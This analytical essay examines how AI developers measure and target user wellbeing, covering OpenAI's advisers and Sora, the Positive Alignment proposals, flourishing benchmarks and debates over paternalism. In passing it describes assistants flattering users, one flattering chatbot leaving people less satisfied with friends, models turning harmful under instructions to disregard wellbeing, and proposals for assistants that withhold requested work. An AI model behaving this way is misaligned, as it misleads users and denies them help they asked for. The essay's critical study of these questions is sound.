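OpenAI has also recruited outside researchers in fields such as psychology, paediatrics and human-computer interaction, whom it introduced in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). They meet the company regularly to advise on sensitive conversations and safeguards. Before the council was announced, they had helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* counted eight members at the launch, and by June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six.

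The council advises OpenAI but doesn't make its decisions. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, said that council members would help "define and measure well-being" and that the company would remain accountable for its choices. The October announcement mentions early discussions about what wellbeing consists of, but gives no definition or measure.

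Experts have had a more concrete influence on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. More than 90 physicians in over 30 countries helped OpenAI write scoring guides for long conversations. Later, more than 170 mental health experts helped the company improve its default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this work cut the responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes a wider benchmark built with more than 80 licensed experts. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies.

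The standard here is set by people other than the user, and few people would want it otherwise in a crisis. Someone who is suicidal may rate an answer highly because it helps them end their life, and if they die they can't come to regret it. The case for an outside standard is weaker for everyday stress, because clinicians disagree about how much a listener should give advice rather than just listen, and so do the people being listened to.

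All of these tests only grade answers. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduced the main exception, a joint project that included the four-week trial with MIT. The trial followed people over time but had no comparison group without a chatbot.

### Sora's six-month test

OpenAI set its most demanding wellbeing test for Sora, an app for making AI-generated videos and watching them in a feed. When the app launched in September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than if they hadn't used it. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would close the service. The company also said that it wasn't optimising for time spent in the feed and would periodically ask users about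 their wellbeing.

This is a much better target than watch time or a star rating because it covers a long period and the user's whole life, and there is a consequence for missing it. But it still relies on self-report, and the question is unusually hard to answer because people have to compare their life with one they never lived. Someone who spent the winter making funny videos with a cousin can't know whether they would otherwise have joined a choir. They might also credit Sora for six good months that were due more to a new job.

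The result of a majority vote depends on which users answer. Suppose 10,000 people join an app and 6,000 of them stop using it within a month. Of the 4,000 who remain, 2,400 say their lives are better, so the app passes with 60%. If 1,200 of those who left would say the same, the true figure is 3,600 in 10,000, or 36%, and the app fails. A majority vote also doesn't measure how much better or worse people's lives became, so an app that slightly pleased 51% of its users and badly harmed the other 49% would pass.

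OpenAI had a good opportunity to measure this properly, because Sora was at first open only to people with an invitation. It could have run the waiting-list experiment suggested earlier for new feeds, letting in a random half of those who asked to join and surveying both halves about their lives six months later, including people who had stopped using the app. It could then have compared the difference between the groups with what users said about Sora's effect on them. If the two matched, companies could rely on the much cheaper retrospective question for other products. The waiting group would still have had some exposure to Sora, since their friends might have been using it, and six months is a long time to keep keen customers out.

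In March 2026, just under six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was shutting down the Sora app. Press reports attributed the decision to the cost of generating video and a shift towards business products. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any answers to Altman's question, so the closure isn't evidence that anyone ran the test or that Sora failed it.

### The *Positive Alignment* programme

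*Positive Alignment*, a May 2026 paper by Laukkonen and colleagues, defines positive alignment as developing AI systems that remain safe and cooperative and also actively support human and ecological flourishing in a way that is "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored". Polycentric means that many legitimate bodies oversee the systems, and user-authored means that people decide for themselves what their flourishing consists of. The group includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the paper presents their own view, not the policy of those companies.

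They contrast this with "negative alignment", or preventing harm, which they consider necessary but incomplete. An assistant can follow every safety rule and still waste people's time or flatter them. They compare the field to psychology, where research focused on illness for most of the twentieth century before turning to what makes lives go well. They also hope that a positive aim would prevent some harms that developers now fix one at a time. For example, a model trained to support someone's long-term good might not need a separate rule against flattery.

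The same paper criticizes training on preferences for several reasons. People may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding. Their preferences change as they grow older or move between social settings. A reward signal has to put all values on a single scale, but some values can't be traded against each other that way. And learning people's preferences doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

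Someone who favors satisfaction as the aim can accept much of this. The first criticism applies to what people prefer in the moment, and is weaker against the delayed surveys suggested earlier for personal advice. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves list four families of theories about the good life, and in one of them it consists of fulfilling informed desires, including desires about what to want. On that view, satisfaction is a large part of flourishing if people have thought carefully enough about what they want. The criticism that some preferences are unacceptable is harder to answer this way, because a person can reflect at length and still want to humiliate a colleague.

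The paper's proposals cover the whole of a model's development:

| Stage | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Setting goals | Write tests for moral reasoning, even-handedness and dimensions of flourishing before training begins |
| Choosing data | Add cross-cultural ethics and examples of people treating each other well, as well as removing toxic text |
| Early training on text | Test for moral reasoning and cultural competence while these abilities are forming |
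| Later training on feedback | Score traits such as honesty separately, and collect data on interactions that last a long time |
| Memory | Keep track of a person's goals and distinguish lasting projects from impulses |
| Agents | Reward negotiation, reciprocity and de-escalation as well as completed tasks |

Scoring traits separately would make conflicts between them easier to see. If an update made answers more comforting but less honest, the developer would notice both changes, whereas a single total might hide them. Someone would still have to decide how much honesty to give up for more comfort, just as someone has to choose the weights in a ranking score.

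The most powerful and riskiest proposal concerns memory, which Laukkonen and colleagues suggest could let an assistant put someone's long-term projects and reflective values ahead of impulsive requests. They also want models trained to resist, when needed, short-term preferences that conflict with the user's stated long-term goals. In the example of the script, such an assistant might hold back the finished code at eleven at night because of what the person said in January. OpenAI's Spec would leave the choice to the person. Laukkonen and colleagues insist that users should authorise this kind of guidance, but a goal can become outdated after that. The person may have given up on programming in February and not thought to tell the assistant.

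Their analogy with medicine has a similar limit. They point out that a doctor promotes health and doesn't merely follow the patient's instructions. But patients go to a doctor for their health, while many people open an assistant for tasks such as formatting a table. The analogy is much stronger when a user asks whether to stop taking a medicine.

The paper recommends following people over time and recording changes in their autonomy, skills and resilience as well as their mood. Since that is slow, it also suggests quick proxies, such as whether a conversation increases someone's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness (feeling connected to others). These proxies would have the same problem as any surrogate index. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot and ended up less satisfied with their friends and family.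 A developer who measured relatedness at the end of each chat might well have counted that chatbot as a success.

A better proposal is the paper's "scaffolded success", in which an assistant helps with a task while building the person's ability to do it alone. Suppose that with one assistant, 95 of 100 people finish a spreadsheet today and 30 can make a similar one alone next month. With a second assistant, 85 finish today and 60 can make one alone next month. Both figures come from observed performance, so they don't depend on how users feel about the assistant. The developer would still need to know which users wanted to learn, because the first assistant is better for someone who just needs the spreadsheet.

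### Scoring answers for flourishing

Some researchers have tried to measure flourishing with a score that developers can compete on. The best-known attempt is the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025). It comes from Gloo, which provides technology to churches and other faith organisations.

The benchmark has 1,229 questions in seven dimensions. Six correspond to the domains in VanderWeele's longer measure, and the seventh is faith and spirituality. Some questions have a correct answer. For the others, language models grade the reply against written criteria. They can also grade it on dimensions other than the one the question was written for, so advice about debt might gain or lose marks for its effect on a marriage.

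The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the dimension scores together and takes the root:

overall score = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d₇)^(1/7)

The geometric mean penalises uneven performance more than an ordinary average does, and a zero in any dimension would make the whole score zero. Hilliard and colleagues chose it so that a model couldn't make up for bad advice about relationships with excellent advice about money. VanderWeele's index for people uses an ordinary average, which allows this.

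In the first results, from July 2025, the best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100. Models did worst on faith, character and meaning. Every model fell below the level the researchers considered acceptable in at least one dimension. Those models are now well over a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current assistants would do.

Including faith has a large effect on the overall score. Suppose a model scores 80 in six dimensions and 35 in faith. Its geometric mean is about 71, compared with 74 for an ordinary average and 80 if faith is left out. A developer who wanted to climb the ranking would therefore gain fastest by improving the model's faith score.

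There is a reasonable case for including faith in a test of wellbeing. Billions of people regard religion as central to a good life, and an assistant that treats a question about prayer as a question about stress relief serves them badly. Leaving faith out isn't neutral, because the test would then overlook an assistant's failure to help religious users. But the scoring criteria matter. Few people would object to testing whether an assistant can accurately tell a Muslim with diabetes about the exemptions from fasting, while many would object if an answer to an atheist who had lost a job scored higher for bringing up God. A fairer design might reward answers for serving the beliefs a user has expressed, but not for introducing others.

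HumaneBench, which the organisation Building Humane Technology released in late 2025, has about 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. Language models again do most of the grading, this time against eight principles that include respecting people's attention, strengthening their abilities and encouraging healthy relationships. Most usefully, the benchmark tests each model three times: with its ordinary settings, with an instruction to put wellbeing first, and with an instruction to disregard wellbeing. Models generally improved when told to put wellbeing first, but about two thirds became actively harmful when told to disregard it.

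Many people use a model through another company's app, with instructions they never see. A model that gives kind advice by default may give very different advice inside a companion app whose owner wants long conversations. The Flourishing AI Benchmark doesn't test how such instructions change a model's advice. HumaneBench does, but it covers much less of what people ordinarily mean by a good life.

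### Do better answers make for better lives?

Both benchmarks rate what a model writes, and Laukkonen and colleagues note that current evaluations of flourishing are largely limited to single questions and answers. A high score could still be good evidence about users' lives if the judges recognise good advice, people follow it, and following it helps. The benchmarks provide evidence only for the first of these conditions, and that evidence is fairly weak because the judges are language models with their own biases. If the judges all favour warm, balanced-sounding prose, a model could raise its score by writing more of it.

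The experiments on feeds give reason for caution about the other two. Any panel of judges would probably rate hiding toxic posts very highly, but doing so seems to have made people more anxious. Harm from an assistant may also build up over many answers without being visible in any one of them. For example, a lonely person might spend 500 evenings typing to an assistant even if every reply was kind, accurate and full of suggestions to call a friend.

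Answer ratings are more informative about harm. If an assistant tells someone in a crisis how to hurt themselves, raters can tell that the answer is bad without a six-month survey. Benchmarks can also compare dozens of models in a day, and outsiders can use them to check a company's claims without access to its users.

A developer could test how well a benchmark score predicts users' wellbeing by randomly assigning consenting users to two versions of an assistant with clearly different scores, then asking about their lives, relationships and skills some months later. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people per group. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so it has enough users for such a trial. If several trials found that higher-scoring versions left people better off, the benchmark would be a useful shortcut for measuring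 wellbeing. If they found no connection, developers could stop trying to raise the score.

### How assistants make money

OpenAI argues that subscriptions align its interests with its users', because people keep paying for something that helps them. There is a good deal of truth in this, since each message from someone on a flat monthly fee adds to the company's costs, and it gains nothing from prolonging conversations for their own sake. But the company does need subscribers to feel each month that they can't do without the product, and someone who has forgotten how to write their own letters is less likely to cancel than someone who has learned.

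Advertising gives AI developers the same incentive to maximise engagement that social media feeds have, since longer and more frequent conversations leave room for more adverts. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, promising that they wouldn't influence answers and that it wouldn't optimise for time spent. At about the same time, Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of adverts, partly because they would create an incentive to maximise engagement. Meta had already begun using people's conversations with its AI to choose the adverts they see. In its Model Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising answers for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment is useful, but how much it constrains OpenAI depends on who decides which time is beneficial.

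In October 2025, hours after OpenAI announced its wellbeing council, Sam Altman said that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults. His stated reason was to "treat adult users like adults" (Engadget, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*), and he defended the decision against critics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The council appeared to oppose the feature. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the warnings included the phrase "sexy suicide coach", and Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

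Respect for adults' choices and a wish for revenue were both reasons to launch the feature, so we can't tell from the announcement which mattered more to OpenAI. In March 2026 the company postponed the launch indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems, but said the feature was still coming. The advisers may have had some influence, but OpenAI didn't say so.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that guides them towards solutions instead of just giving answers, and that is not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for them. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) calls this an admission that the company knows how to make its product less harmful and leaves the harms in for adults because they are profitable. That goes too far, because many adults would be annoyed if they asked for an essay and got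 a lesson. It is less clear why adults would want a chatbot to suggest it has feelings for them, and OpenAI could at least offer them the same settings as teenagers.

Personal agents change the incentives again. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a person connects. Zuckerberg said in October that Meta's rival agent, Muse, had gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks.

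An agent can be very valuable without taking up the user's attention. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that an agent could book a doctor's appointment or plan a birthday party while the user was out of the app. Time spent then stops being a useful warning sign of dependence, because someone can rely on an agent for nearly everything and look at it for two minutes a day. Leaving also gets harder as the user connects more accounts and the agent learns more of their habits, so a renewed subscription is weaker evidence of satisfaction than it was for a chatbot. If a developer earns a commission on purchases, it profits when the agent buys more, whether or not the user needed what it bought.

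Suppose an AI agent answers friends' messages on a user's behalf. The replies are prompt and warm, the user rates them highly and renews every month, and time in the app falls to almost nothing. The product would be succeeding by every measure that OpenAI named in 2025. But if asked, the user might say they are unhappy with their friendships, and so might the friends.

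## Does aiming at flourishing impose someone's values on users?

If that user did say they were unhappy, the developer would have a good reason to change the agent. But suppose the user is delighted with it and says so whenever anyone asks. A developer who redesigns the agent anyway, because friends ought to write to each other themselves, is acting on the developer's idea of friendship instead of the user's. Critics of flourishing as a target worry that it invites this kind of interference everywhere. Their charge runs as follows:

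1. Any flourishing target ranks some ways of living above others.
2. Reasonable people disagree about the ranking.
3. A recommender or assistant tuned to the target acts on the ranking out of sight, without its users' consent.
4. Therefore, the system imposes its authors' values on its users.

Three hypothetical cases help test the replies. A viewer watches three hours of short videos every night and is content with that. A poet shows new poems to an assistant and asks only for praise. A recluse is happy living alone and rarely speaking to anyone, but scores low on a scale that measures relationships.

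The recluse's score depends heavily on the scale. On VanderWeele's index, people rate how far they agree that "I am content with my friendships and relationships", and a contented recluse could answer 10 out of 10. A scale that counted close friends or weekly conversations would put the same person near zero. So a company can leave more of the ranking to its users by asking how content they are with a part of life instead of how much of it they have. But it can't leave the ranking entirely to them, because somebody chose to include relationships and not, say, solitude.

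### Is satisfaction any more neutral?

One reply is that all three premises are true but don't count against flourishing in particular. A company that aims at satisfaction also has to choose what to ask users, when to ask and how to score the answers, and users seldom hear about these choices.

A viewer might give a clip four stars out of five right after watching it, then give the whole evening two stars the next morning. A company that asks after each clip will tend to lengthen the session, while one that asks in the morning may shorten it. How the company combines the ratings also matters. If one feed gets ratings of 5, 5, 2 and 2 and another gets 4, 4, 4 and 1, the first has the higher average (3.5 against 3.25), but the second has more videos with at least four stars (three against two). The ratings alone don't show which feed satisfied the viewer more. Companies have also picked survey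 questions because the answers predicted return visits, which is not a neutral reason.

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, Alexandrova defines a "mixed claim" as an empirical generalisation about something whose definition relies on a normative standard. "This feed improves wellbeing" is a mixed claim, and so is "this feed serves people better" when the evidence is a star rating. Alexandrova advises keeping such claims and working out principles for using them legitimately. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that safety rules also contain values. Few people object when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but the same model may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, which also reflects a view about what matters.

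Someone who favours satisfaction can accept all this and still argue that measuring satisfaction imposes much less on users. The company writes the question, but the user decides the answer, which the company may dislike. With many flourishing scales, the company also decides in advance which answers describe a good life. The recluse and a neighbour who gives a party every weekend can both be fully satisfied, but the neighbour will always score higher on a scale that counts friends.

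This defence works best when the question lets people apply their own standards. An essay from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life satisfaction is the only account of wellbeing on which people decide what makes their own lives go well, though the essay itself rejects the idea that people decide this as implausible. If wellbeing is pleasure, pleasure is good for people whether or not they agree. So a company that trains its assistant on how pleasant each answer felt has also adopted a theory of the good life, which may be wrong for a poet who would rather improve than feel good.

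### Content with little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum give a reason not to judge how well someone's life is going by contentment alone. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with their lot. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable but argues that other things are too. He also notes that people can sensibly say they still value something they have learnt to be happy without. This is a problem for satisfaction surveys, because a person's rating may conflict with their own values and not just with an outsider's.

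Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to what they can get. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* repeats Sen's example of a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine. In it, 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently were not angry about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government and did not want to return to their old way of life.

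Nussbaum's account of central capabilities is an objection to the second premise. She thinks that informed people who are free from intimidation would largely agree on a short list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as staying healthy, learning to read and living safe from violence. People who gain these capabilities seldom want to give them up. Disagreement that comes from never having had them is weak evidence against the list.

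But adjustment isn't always bad. Nussbaum thinks people are often better off for dropping ambitions like her childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world. She argues that the psychology can be much the same in her case and in that of the women in Andhra Pradesh, so distinguishing them requires an account of what people have a right to expect.

Two viewers might have identical viewing logs and star ratings, even though one works two jobs in a town with no evening buses and has stopped hoping for anything better to do, while the other has money, friends and free time and likes short videos. Even for the first viewer, the app can't provide evening buses, and hiding the videos would take away one of the few pleasures they have.

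The recluse is even harder to judge, because one who left a busy social life and prefers the quiet has tried both, while one who was shunned by classmates and gave up on people at fifteen may have adapted to being alone. Outsiders often get such judgements wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* reports that disability advocates dispute the assumption that disabled people lead far worse lives just because of their disabilities. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's observation that most people in the 1950s thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight. *Disability, rationality, and justice* argues for a balance between treating people's own assessments as definitive and ignoring them entirely. A company looking at a million low scores on a relationships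 scale can easily lose that balance.

Nussbaum's account also gives designers less licence than it first seems to. It concerns basic principles that a constitution should guarantee, such as access to clean water, rather than how someone spends an evening. Its goal is capability, meaning what people are able to do, rather than what they choose to do. One of her examples is Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman who regretted giving up the veil but strongly opposed forcing other Pakistani women to wear it. By the same reasoning, a company worried about isolation should ask whether people could see friends if they wanted to, not how often they do. Someone who could see friends but prefers to be alone doesn't have a problem the company needs to fix.

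In his lectures, Sen also describes a ranking that would make a flourishing target less intrusive. It needs a list of valued things but no weights. One life is better than another if it has more of something on the list and no less of anything else, and all other pairs stay unranked. A feed could rank a clip above one that is both duller and less informative. If one clip is funnier and the other teaches more, the list doesn't rank them, and the feed could use the viewer's own ratings. The recluse's life and the neighbour's would also stay unranked if solitude is on the list.

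### Better off, as judged by themselves

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential attempt to help people without choosing their goals for them. Their 2008 book *Nudge* defends changing how options are presented, such as by setting a new default or adding a reminder, to make people "better off, as judged by themselves" while leaving them free to choose otherwise. If a recommender could meet that standard, the first premise would lose its force, because the only ranking built into the recommender's target would be the user's own.

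Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which knows the route better than the driver but goes where the driver wants. He divides nudges into three groups:

- Some help people reach a goal they already have. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and is glad of his doctor's text messages.
- Some help with self-control. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and graphic pictures on the packet finally make him quit.
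- Some create the preference they satisfy. Mary's employer, say, enrols her in a cheap health plan and she prefers it. Had the default been the expensive plan, she would have preferred that.

Much turns on which group a given user belongs to. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, thinks Thaler and Sunstein put far too many people in the first two. Sugden, an economist, imagines asking Jane, who is overweight, why she keeps choosing cake over fruit in the cafeteria. The viewer's answers to a similar questionnaire might include:

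- I always mean to stop at ten o'clock, but I can't.
- I enjoy it, and I don't much want to do anything else in the evening.
- I'll cut down when work gets quieter.
- Most people I know watch as much as I do.
- I do sometimes resolve to stop earlier, but I don't believe in being obsessive about resolutions.

Only someone who gives the first answer admits to failing by their own standards. An expert might see procrastination or a weak excuse in some of the others, but that is the expert's judgement. Someone who gives the last answer has thought about their broken resolutions and approves of having broken them.

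Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, large or small, and 70% said they did. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) replies that the question was very easy to say yes to, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He prefers to count how many people use tools that openly restrict them. One British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a button that let them lock themselves out, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one for every 900 users.

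In the time-limit experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, most participants chose to restrict their own app use. The experiment is close to the test Sugden wanted, and its result supports Sunstein's view. It suggests that many heavy users would welcome help, but it doesn't show that the contented viewer is one of them.

Sugden's deeper objection is to Thaler and Sunstein's frequent appeal to what people would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. This appeal assumes an inner rational agent with settled preferences that bias and distraction keep it from acting on. Sugden sees no psychological evidence for such an agent. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, makes the related point that such "purified" preferences conflict with behavioural economists' own finding that people have no stable ranking of their options.

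If there is no inner judge, a company has to pick one of the user's actual judgements, and these vary with the setting. A viewer may want an early night at six in the evening and another clip at eleven, then wish the next morning that they had spent the time better. The company can't use a judgement that changes with the context to decide which context the person should be in. Sunstein suggests looking at whether people approve afterwards, but Mary approves of either plan. He concedes that in her case there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning some direct inquiry into what would be good for her. Whoever does this uses a standard that isn't Mary's.

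Haybron and Tiberius (2012), in *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy*, would rely on people's values instead of their momentary preferences. Values are probably steadier, which helps in the viewer's case, since the viewer might care a good deal about sleep at any hour. But Haybron and Tiberius accept that there is no canonical way to find out what someone values, and that some indeterminacy will often remain.

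The standard is still useful. Sunstein is right that it rules things out, since a feed that the viewer dislikes both before and after trying it fails on any reading. It also gives no grounds for interfering with the recluse. For the poet, the right response depends on the goal behind the request. If the poet wants to win a prize, constant praise is a poor way to help. If the poet writes for pleasure and wants a kind word at the end of the day, praise serves that goal. An assistant can find out which by asking once, whereas a recommender rarely asks anything before it acts.

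### Guidance that users authorise

Laukkonen and colleagues favour flourishing as an aim but concede most of the first two premises. They write that there is no "view from nowhere", and that many people will find any particular alignment of AI anywhere from less than ideal to harmful. They reply to the third premise by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. A person who just wants their instructions followed could have that instead.

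People hire trainers, tutors and editors to push them, and few would call this an imposition. Sugden makes the same point against Sunstein's GPS example, arguing that "paternalistic" loses its meaning if it covers every expert we voluntarily hire. Similarly, a poet who tells an assistant, "Be hard on my work this month, even if I complain", has asked for the kind of criticism people hire editors to give.

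Default settings make consent much less clear. As with Meta's hidden like counts, many people keep whatever setting they are given. If a company switches on a "flourishing mode" for everyone and a third leave it on, it can't claim that a third authorised the guidance. Starting with the mode off isn't neutral either, because most people who would have liked it will never find it. The company could require a choice at sign-up, with no default, but the wording would still sway people. More people will choose "Help me grow" than "Sometimes withhold what I ask for", though both could describe the same product.

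Consent also means less when the system has helped to produce it. Suppose an assistant spends six months encouraging the recluse to value company, then asks whether to continue. The recluse, who has since joined a choir, says yes. But an assistant that had spent those months praising solitude might have got the same answer. Asking at the start avoids this problem but creates another, because the recluse would have to decide without knowing what singing in a choir is like.

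A company could test how much evidence such a yes provides by randomly giving one of two modes to people who agree to try either, and later asking whether they want to keep it. If 80% of each group say yes, their answers mostly reflect attachment to whatever they have. If 80% want to keep the first mode but only 40% want to keep the second, that is some evidence that people prefer the first. Letting the groups swap modes for a month would give better evidence, because everyone would have tried both, as in Nussbaum's test. The result still would not be conclusive, because one mode might be harder to leave.

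*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes letting users choose how much an assistant pushes back, see a brief reason tied to their stated goals whenever it does, and override it. The paper acknowledges that opting in does not remove all paternalism. But a visible reason helps with the hidden part of the third premise, since the poet can reply that the goal is out of date.

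*Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from their interactions, without waiting for them to state a goal, and then generates actions based on those motivations. Such a system might conclude from the viewer's late-night searches that the videos are a substitute for company. That inference could be right, and more perceptive than anything the viewer would write on a form, but it is still someone else's interpretation. The paper warns that AI outputs often sound authoritative in a way that masks subjective judgements, and it suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. Until the viewer accepts the interpretation, a feed that acts on it is pursuing a goal the viewer hasn't chosen, as it would be if its designers had set the goal themselves.

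### Where the charge bites

"Aiming at flourishing" covers several quite different things that a system might do. The table shows how they would look for the three people.

| | Stopping clear harm | Supporting a stated goal | Promoting a good the user has not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | Removes clips that teach self-injury | Stops at 11 p.m. because the viewer asked it to | Replaces comedy with language lessons |
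| Poet | Won't praise a poem's plan for suicide | Gives frank notes because the poet wants to publish | Holds back praise to build character |
| Recluse | Offers crisis help after a threat of suicide | Sends a reminder to ring a sister, as requested | Keeps suggesting clubs until the score rises |

The charge of imposing values is weakest when the aim is to stop clear harm. This aim also rests on values, but people with very different ideas of a good life mostly agree about self-injury and suicide. Some interventions also protect other people, and *As Judged by Themselves* (Sunstein, 2016) separates those from the harder cases in which only the chooser's welfare is at stake. But a company could stretch "harm" to include loneliness, and use that to justify everything in the last column of the recluse's row. Even when the harm is clear, someone should test the remedy, because hiding toxic posts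 seems to have made readers more anxious.

When a system supports a goal that the user has stated, the third premise is false, as long as the user knows about the help and can end it. Any remaining conflict is between the viewer's own values, as when someone sets a viewing limit at six o'clock and wants another clip at eleven. The system still has to choose which preference to support, and supporting the earlier one can be a mistake if the goal is out of date or if the company's own prompts suggested it.

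All three premises hold when a system quietly promotes a good that the user has not chosen, and none of the replies does much to counter the objection. Aiming at satisfaction isn't neutral either, but that doesn't justify a larger imposition. The argument from adaptive preferences is convincing about hunger and literacy, but much less so about comedy and clubs. The viewer's own judgement doesn't favour the language lessons, and nobody authorised them. The lessons may still do some good if the company is right about what is good for the viewer, but they would still be an imposition.

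A recommender can't entirely avoid imposing someone's values, because it has to put something at the top of the feed even when the user has no preference. Sunstein describes a cafeteria customer, Gretchen, who likes high-calorie meals when they are at the front and likes salad just as much when it is there instead, and someone has to decide which goes at the front. If a viewer would be equally happy with either of two feeds, choosing the one that seems better for people doesn't override a preference, and the company can publish its reason. This justification no longer applies once the viewer starts skipping what that feed recommends.

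An assistant has less excuse than a recommender system for imposing values, since it can suggest something good without steering anyone towards it. It could mention once to the recluse that there is a chess club nearby. If the recluse isn't interested, the assistant should drop the subject, and the developer should not count the recluse's low score for relationships as a failure.

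## Who could set the target, and by what procedure?

Somebody has to decide what goes at the top of a feed when a viewer would be equally happy with two options, and how frank an assistant should be with a poet who hasn't said what kind of feedback they want. Company staff now make most of these decisions, sometimes guided by a written constitution or a council of experts. Users didn't appoint these people and can't remove them, though they can stop using the product. These decisions could instead go to each user, a panel drawn from the public, independent organisations that compete for users, or a government.

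### Each user decides

Nobody has a better claim to set the target for a feed than the person who reads it. Readers can do this through settings or written instructions. A setting can change the ranking rule directly, for example by lowering the weight on predicted comments or removing a topic from the candidates. A written instruction needs a language model to turn it into such changes. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, people can publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and describes what they want more or less of, and their feed changes for three days. The time limit prevents old requests from affecting the feed indefinitely, but someone who never wants to see diet videos again has to keep repeating the request. On Bluesky, people can subscribe to custom feeds that other users have built.

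Written instructions suit assistants particularly well because assistants already follow instructions. ChatGPT, for example, lets people write standing instructions that apply to all their conversations. These change how the assistant responds to one person, but not the reward signal used to train it. A user who writes "don't flatter me" is trying to override behavior the assistant may have learned from other people's ratings.

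According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), typically only a fraction of users adopt the controls that platforms offer. The size of that fraction depends heavily on how the controls are offered. Few people went looking for the setting that hid like counts on Meta's posts, while most participants in the time-limit experiment used a tool that researchers had helped them set up. In *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (2015), Ekstrand and colleagues found that 25% of users on the film site MovieLens tried switching between recommendation algorithms when the site let them. Most of those tried a few and then settled on one. MovieLens is a research site for people who enjoy rating films, so fewer users would probably try switching on a commercial feed.

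If 5% of people change a setting, the company has still chosen the target for the other 95%. This is a serious objection to relying on user control, since people tend to keep whatever default they are given, whether or not they are content with it. A company can reduce the problem by asking everyone once, in plain words, what the target should be, and then sticking to the answer. The company would still write the question, but far more people would make a choice.

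Settings also can't solve problems that users share. Students in the TikTok experiment would have paid for everyone at their university to leave the app, but a student's own settings can't make their friends leave. Nor can someone's settings stop their neighbours from reading false rumours about them.

### Twenty people design a feed for someone else

Kim and colleagues' experiment bears on both user control and public panels because participants made choices about feeds on behalf of an invented person. The researchers first gave young American social media users one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and recorded what they engaged with. Each person then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers invited people to an interview if they had engaged with low-quality news but given it at most one coin.

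The final 20 participants were aged 19 to 24. Each chose one of three personas (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and described the values that should guide that persona's feed. They then picked and ranked posts from a set of 15 and compared their ranking with one based on total engagement.

The participants' feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top than the engagement ranking did, and resembled it even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a value, and only five mentioned entertainment. Their feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, while in the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference removed posts from the other political side. The difference may be because the participants were choosing for somebody else. Since the feed was for another person, one liberal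 participant refused to drop conservative outlets just because of their politics.

The study is too small and too selective to show what young adults in general want. The researchers excluded four people who showed no gap between what they clicked on and what they said they wanted. Even in a random sample, 11 people out of 20 would be consistent with a population share anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The engagement ranking was also a weak baseline, because it used each post's total reactions on Facebook and wasn't tailored to the persona. Nobody used the feeds afterwards, so the study can't show whether people would have read them.

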